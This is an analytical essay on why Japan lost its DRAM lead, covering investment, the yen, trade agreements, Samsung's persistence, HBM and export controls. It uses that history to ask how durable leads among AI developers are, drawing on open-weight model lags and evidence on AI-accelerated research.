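Investment fell sharply after 1990, as we would expect if capital was scarce. But it began to recover in 1993, when profits were at their lowest, and almost doubled over the next two years. NEC invested ¥210 billion in 1994 and Hitachi ¥185 billion in 1995, the most either had spent in a year since at least 1980. Toshiba and Fujitsu also reached new highs in 1995. That year the four firms together invested over a third more than at the 1984 peak, and the increase in dollars was much larger because the yen had strengthened.

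Most of the investment must have come from sources other than current profits, such as borrowing or the cash that firms set aside as their equipment wears out. Companies that could not raise money would hardly have made these investments.

Japanese firms could still have been short of money at a critical time. Samsung was moving to larger wafers in the early 1990s, and a two-year delay could have hurt Japanese firms even if they spent heavily afterwards. But VLSI Research attributes the delay to their commitment in 1991 to plants for the older 150mm wafers, which left them unable to afford 200mm plants in 1993. If that is right, they had spent the money on the wrong plants. Parsons's figures fit this explanation only partly, because every firm but Fujitsu was already cutting its total investment in 1991.

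Scarce capital is a more plausible explanation for the years after 1996, but not until 1998. In 1997, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu together invested only about 12% less than in 1995, although DRAM prices had collapsed. By 1998, Hitachi's after-tax profit was down to ¥10 billion, from ¥72 billion two years earlier, and a company in that position has good reason to stop funding a business that loses money.

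Japanese chipmakers were losing money on DRAM before capital became scarce. Korea also had a severe financial crisis in 1997, which forced its weaker chipmakers to merge, yet it still overtook Japan in DRAM at about that time. Scarce capital probably affected when the Japanese groups gave up, but it does not explain why they were losing so much on DRAM.

The timing of the yen's rise also fits this explanation poorly. Much of the rise came in the late 1980s, when Japan's share of DRAM was at its peak, and the yen had stopped strengthening by the time Japanese chip sales began to shrink. Chuma and Hashimoto therefore doubt that exchange rates caused the sudden decline.

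They put more weight on the Korean won, which lost value against the yen for about 25 years. On their trend line, 1,000 won was worth about ¥340 in 1981 and ¥130 in 1996. Korean wages and prices rose faster than Japanese ones, so Samsung's real advantage was smaller than the fall in the won, but the weaker won probably helped it undercut its Japanese rivals.

### Miller's view: too much money

Miller gives nearly the opposite explanation in *Chip War*, where he blames "government-backed overinvestment" and argues that cheap capital encouraged Japanese chipmakers "to think less about profit and more about output". In extracts from the book in Principus' *Chris Miller*, he also writes that Japan's dominance was already eroding when its stock market crashed. In an interview, Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, he says the firms erred by pursuing market share instead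 of profit and by neglecting software.

Capital could have been both cheap in the 1980s and scarce in the 1990s, since firms that borrow easily must later repay. The overinvestment explanation also fits the peaks in Japanese investment in 1984 and 1995, which both came just before prices collapsed. It fits the years in between less well, because investment was falling in 1991 and 1992. Miller's remark in the interview that hardly any of the firms made money is also hard to reconcile with the profits reported for 1988.

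Some of the book's details are doubtful too. It gives Japan 90% of the DRAM market in the late 1980s, while other sources put the peak at 75% to 80%. It also describes the 1986 agreement as an export quota, although the agreement set minimum prices. That description is partly right, because MITI restricted quantities to raise those prices.

Flamm (2024), in a review of Miller's *Chip War*, complains that Miller says little about the effects of trade policy and implausibly credits Micron with the American chip industry's revival in the 1990s. Flamm rightly points out that most of the growth in American chip sales in that decade came from products other than memory, above all microprocessors, microcontrollers and logic chips designed for particular uses. But he is a little unfair to Miller, who also gives much of the credit to Intel's move into microprocessors.

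### The move to other chips

A microprocessor carries out a program's instructions, and software written for one family of microprocessors won't normally run on another. A company that made PCs for Windows therefore couldn't replace Intel's chip with just any other processor, though it could easily switch from one DRAM supplier to another. Intel had won the contract for IBM's first personal computer in 1980, and Intel's chip design spread with the PC. Miller argues in the Noahpinion interview that no Japanese chipmaker had a product protected by software in this way.

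Japanese firms did make many other chips. In 1988 memory was only 30% of NEC's chip production and 34% of Hitachi's. According to VLSI Research, Japanese firms also planned their own microprocessor design, called TRON. But they did not win a large share of the most profitable new business.

A country can lose market share in this way without losing a single sale to a competitor. Suppose microprocessors are 10% of the chip market, and Japanese firms have 10% of microprocessor sales and 50% of everything else. Their share of the whole market is

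0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%

If microprocessors grow to 20% of the market and nothing else changes, the Japanese share falls from 46% to 42%. These numbers are invented, but Hutcheson's *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry* also gives 46% as the actual peak of Japan's share of all chips, in 1988. The share fell slowly at first, then faster from 1992, and by 1994 it was back to its 1983 level.

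Chip design was also separating from manufacturing. Designing a chip costs far less than building a plant, so new companies began to design chips and pay foundries to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, became the leading foundry. Its charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name, so customers did not have to worry about competition from it.

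Japanese firms offered contract manufacturing too, but they asked for detailed knowledge of the chips they made. Negrine and colleagues report that designers feared the firms would use their ideas. The fear was reasonable because the same firms sold their own chips and electronic products. Samsung later had a similar problem as a foundry because it competed with many of its customers in smartphones.

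Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, argue that a chip firm develops its skills by working with its customers. Such skills are hard to learn and hard to abandon, so when demand changes, a firm can be very good at serving customers who no longer matter as much. That would help to explain why the Japanese groups were slow to adapt to the PC.

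The structure of Japanese business also made it hard for new firms to replace established ones. Lifetime employment discouraged engineers from leaving to found companies. In 2004 Japan had more than 50 electronics companies with revenues above $1 billion, and all had been founded before 1968. The established groups kept making a wide range of chips, and when they merged their chip businesses, the merged units often still acted like separate companies.

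Experts had recently admired this structure. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the American industry "too fragmented" and recommended consolidation. Within a few years, small American firms that specialized in design were among the industry's main strengths. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that no industrial structure is best in all circumstances.

The shift to other chips explains Japan's declining share of the whole chip market much better than its loss of DRAM. Computers with microprocessors still needed memory, and the DRAM market kept growing into the mid-1990s. Micron prospered while making almost nothing but DRAM. Samsung also belonged to a large, diversified group, so that structure alone can't have ruined the Japanese memory business. A successful microprocessor could have brought in profits to support memory during a slump, but it would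 not have made Hitachi's DRAMs cheaper to produce.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Japan's DRAM business declined in two stages. From the late 1980s to 1995 it lost market share, but its sales kept growing. After 1995 sales fell, and companies began to leave the business. The trade agreement helps to explain the first stage, because high prices gave Samsung and Micron money to grow. Scarce capital may have contributed by delaying Japanese investment between 1991 and 1993. Neither fits the sudden change in 1996, when the American price floors had long since ended and Japanese investment was close to a record high.

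The collapse in DRAM prices fits that date much better. Chuma and Hashimoto attribute it mainly to worldwide excess capacity, which the Japanese firms had added to by spending heavily in 1994 and 1995. The technology was also advancing faster. Flamm notes that chip prices fell at unprecedented rates after 1994, and that an industry-wide research effort involving the American consortium SEMATECH aimed to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. Japanese firms entered this period with plenty of new capacity, but their chips were still larger than Micron's and their factories soon became slower than Samsung's.

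## What does the case suggest about leads in chips and AI today?

Japan lost its DRAM lead mainly because competitors learned to make the same chip more cheaply. A lead should therefore last longer where competitors can't easily offer the same product, and Miller draws roughly this lesson for today's chips. In the 2023 Noahpinion interview, he points to Nvidia, the main designer of AI processors. He thinks its real protection is CUDA, a programming interface that Nvidia spent years and billions of dollars developing and that everyone in the industry knows. He also thinks China is repeating Japan's mistake of putting market share before profit.

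Miller draws no direct lesson there about AI models. They have less of this protection because people can ask any language model the same question in plain English, while programs written for CUDA have to be changed to run on a competitor's chip.

*How America outcompeted Japan* (Frey, 2025) compares Washington's present fear of China with its fear of Japan in the 1980s, when American firms had just left the DRAM business. Frey's book *How Progress Ends*, also from 2025, argues that centralized systems are good at improving known technologies and decentralized systems at finding new ones. Japan's large groups excelled at memory chips, while American start-ups built the personal computer and software industries, partly because antitrust cases had restrained IBM and AT&T. This suggests that the United States should worry about keeping its own markets competitive as well as about China. Frey's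 argument explains why Japan missed the new markets but not why it lost DRAM, because Samsung was at least as centralized as the Japanese groups it beat.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different reason why Japan's success in chips mattered less than Americans feared. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it throughout the economy. Japan led in several parts of the electronics industry but never overtook the United States in productivity, which Ding attributes to America's wider use of computers and larger supply of people trained to work with them. On this view, a country could lose the lead in AI models and still gain more from AI than the country that makes the best ones. DRAM fits the argument fairly well, since American computer makers benefited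 from cheap Japanese memory. But Ding is writing about the power of nations over decades, so his theory can't be used to predict how long a company will stay ahead.

### Why Samsung's lead lasted

Samsung's history is the best evidence that a lead in memory chips can last. Before Samsung, a new company usually took first place with each generation of chips. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and held that position for more than thirty years, selling much the same commodity as the Japanese firms had.

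One reason is that plants became so expensive. Suppose the DRAM market is worth $30 billion a year, a new plant costs $3 billion, and every firm reinvests 25% of its sales. A firm with 30% of the market has $2.25 billion to invest each year, enough for a new plant every 16 months. A firm with 10% has $0.75 billion, enough for one every four years, which is longer than a typical generation of chips. These numbers are invented, but they show how reinvestment can keep the largest firm ahead even if it is no better at making chips. In the early years Samsung also reinvested a larger share of its revenue than others. Shin reports that its chip division spent 39.8% on plant and equipment from 1987 to 1992, against an industry average of 20.5%.

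Buying early also became more valuable. According to Samsung's figures, a 300mm wafer normally required 1.7 times the investment of the older 200mm wafer and produced 2.3 times the output. Samsung bought early and during a recession, so it paid only 1.3 times as much. It therefore invested 24% less per chip than a firm paying the normal price (1.3 / 1.7 ≈ 76%). At the previous change of wafer size, the equivalent saving was 14%.

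Shin also credits flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off and let Samsung use its manufacturing skills in a second large market. Toshiba developed new generations of flash faster, but Samsung mass-produced them sooner and took the lead, much as it had in DRAM. The growing number of memory standards also favoured established firms, presumably because a small maker could not afford to design and test chips for all of them.

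Samsung's methods still leaked. In 2001 one of its senior engineers moved to Hynix, a struggling company formed from the chip businesses of Hyundai and LG, and set up Samsung's production system there. Shin, who interviewed the engineer, considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery. By 2004 Hynix was the second-largest DRAM maker, but it did not displace Samsung.

### The price war of 2006–12

The industry then went through what Lee calls a chicken game, in which every firm loses money but keeps producing in the hope that another will give up first. Staying in makes sense if

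(chance of outlasting the others) × (later profits) > (losses until then)

A firm with low costs and plenty of cash has smaller losses and a better chance of surviving, so it has more reason to continue. Its competitors may know this and still stay in the market, because they have already paid for their plants and would recover little by closing them.

Memory makers expanded in 2006, partly because they expected Microsoft's Windows Vista, which needed more memory than earlier versions, to increase demand. Demand was lower than they expected, and the price of a common 512Mb chip fell from about $6 to under $1 in roughly two years. Qimonda, the main European producer, became insolvent in January 2009, and most of the Taiwanese firms later gave up on commodity DRAM.

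Elpida, the last Japanese maker of commodity DRAM, received public money in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Micron bought it the next year, and Micron's share of all memory sales rose from 12.8% to 21.6%. The purchase left three large DRAM makers: Samsung, Micron and SK hynix (formerly Hynix).

Japan led the memory chip market when newcomers such as Samsung could still enter it. By 2013 a newcomer needed billions of dollars and faced three experienced producers that had all survived a six-year price war. Samsung's lead lasted partly because it won as the market was becoming harder to enter.

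### High-bandwidth memory and CXMT

The first serious threat to Samsung came from a new kind of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor, with wires running vertically through the stack. The amount of data it can deliver per second depends on the number of data connections and the speed of each:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = connections × gigabits per second per connection / 8

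An HBM3 memory stack has 1,024 data connections, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives 819 gigabytes per second in total. An ordinary memory module with 64 connections at the same speed gives 51 gigabytes per second. AI processors need the faster memory because they otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data.

SK hynix developed the first HBM with the chip designer AMD in 2013 and became Nvidia's main supplier, while Samsung's later versions took longer to pass Nvidia's tests. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that SK hynix had 62% of HBM sales in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. HBM is expensive, so it also changed the ranking for DRAM as a whole. Counterpoint put SK hynix first in the first quarter of 2025, with 36% of DRAM revenue to Samsung's 34%. Samsung was back in first place by the end of that year, probably helped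 by its size and cash, although these had not kept it ahead in HBM.

China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, is trying to enter the DRAM market despite the cost. It started with technology from Qimonda, one of the companies that lost the price war. According to its listing prospectus, CXMT had about 4% of world DRAM sales in the second quarter of 2025. A large home market and government backing make its losses easier to bear, but American rules limit the machines it can buy.

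### How quickly do followers catch up in AI?

The clearest evidence on copying in AI comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each model's weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high on a common index:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
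|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

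Other measures give longer gaps. On an index built by the research group Epoch AI, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Leading companies also have unreleased models, so their research lead is longer than any of these figures.

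Even a ten-month gap is short by DRAM standards. When Samsung had its first working 64K chip in December 1983, the 256K generation had begun more than a year earlier, and Samsung took another nine years to reach first place. But AI moves much faster. DRAM generations lasted about three years, while by Raschka's dates Claude Fable 5.1 came out only 84 days after Claude Fable 5. A follower three months behind in AI is therefore about one release behind, which is similar to Samsung's position in 1983.

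Companies can also regain lost ground with a single release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on another index in September 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line had scored 30. This resembles the years when NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi took turns leading the DRAM market.

A lead in what AI models can do looks less durable than Japan's lead in DRAM, judging by how quickly rivals copy each. A company may keep its customers for longer than its technical lead, because they trust it or have built their software around its products, and test scores don't measure this.

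### Who could keep investing in a slump?

AI companies haven't yet been through anything like the DRAM slump of 1985. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a milder test. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Share prices can fall without a drop in demand for AI, but lower prices make it harder for companies to raise money.

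A company with profits from other businesses can afford to discount for longer, as the Japanese groups could when they competed with smaller American chipmakers. Google can draw on its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside investors to pay for their growth. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price, which brought its cost per task on Artificial Analysis's tests to $1.99, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon used more than twice as many tokens (pieces of text) per task as Astra, and at full price it would cost $3.98 per task.

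But a company with money may not keep spending it. The large Japanese chipmakers also belonged to rich groups, yet they cut their investment sharply after 1984. Shin thinks Samsung persisted partly because its founding family controlled the whole group and could keep directing money to memory, whereas professional managers ran the Japanese groups. Google's founders hold a majority of its votes, so it could probably choose to keep investing too.

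In a long slump, a lead that depends on new money from investors would be less durable than Japan's was in 1985. Google's lead would probably be more durable than Japan's, if its owners still wanted to fund it.

### Controls on the follower

The 1986 agreement restrained Japan, then the leader, and left Korean firms free to undercut it. American export controls instead restrain a challenger. Since October 2022, they have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines for making them, although the US government has loosened and tightened the rules several times.

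Samsung's rise shows how much export controls can matter for chips. In 1989 Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its raw materials. Korean chipmakers could concentrate on manufacturing because other countries sold them the same machines that the leaders used. A Chinese chipmaker without that access has to wait for local suppliers to catch up as well. The Dutch company ASML took three decades to develop the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuit pattern on the wafer. Miller said in 2023 that even if China built its own version within five years, it would still be well behind, because Western toolmakers would have moved on.

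Miller argued that China had made self-sufficiency a goal by 2014, long before the controls. He was responding to the common objection that controls push China to become self-sufficient and so create the competitor they are meant to stop. He was more cautious about extending the controls to older technology, where China has more capacity to replace American tools. He also noted that China was still spending billions of dollars a year on American chips, which helped fund American firms. Wider controls would put that income at risk.

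The effect of chip controls on AI models is harder to see. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has the best open-weight model, about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo by Raschka's measure, although Amazon faces no limit on the chips it can buy. Chinese models might be even closer to the frontier without the controls, so this doesn't prove that the controls have failed. But laboratories can also learn from published research and the output of competitors' models, which chip controls do little to prevent.

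Some AI leaders are also discussing limits on themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures for this purpose in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The purpose is safety, but if only the leaders took part, the competitive effect could resemble that of the 1986 agreement, with followers outside it free to catch up.

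For now, policy makes the American lead more durable than Japan's was. The effect is probably strong for advanced chips and weaker for models.

### Does a lead in AI feed itself?

In DRAM, experience with one generation of chips usually gave a company little advantage in the next. AI could be different if today's best model helps its owner build a better one. A leader's advantage would then grow with each generation, and past patterns in the chip industry would be a poor guide to AI.

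The most striking evidence for this comes from OpenAI's records of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The standard measure of error at this stage, called loss or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

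In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After February it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

The timing fits the idea that AI is speeding up AI research, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that, once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, progress should slow again when the backlog runs out. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss measures only part of what makes a model useful,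 because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the laboratory's research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. Weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because he was including AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models. The October report is the better evidence because it formally assessed whether AI had accelerated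 the work.

Outsiders have trouble checking how much AI speeds up research inside a company. METR, the research organization where Cotra and Denain work, also studied this at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could still learn a lot from that information, as chipmakers learned from one another.

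Faster progress can widen a lead even if followers stay the same number of months behind. The gap in capability is roughly

gap = rate of progress × time lag

A follower three months behind would trail by 0.0055 in log-perplexity at OpenAI's earlier rate of improvement, and by 0.039 at the rate since February. If the extra capability then helped the leader's research, the lag in months should begin to grow too, but Raschka's figures show no clear trend of that kind. Followers can also use the leaders' public models in their own research, so the leader's special advantage comes mainly from what it hasn't released.

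A self-reinforcing lead would last much longer than Japan's did, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that any company has one. If followers took steadily longer to catch up, especially on private tests, that would be better evidence of such a lead than fast progress at a single company.
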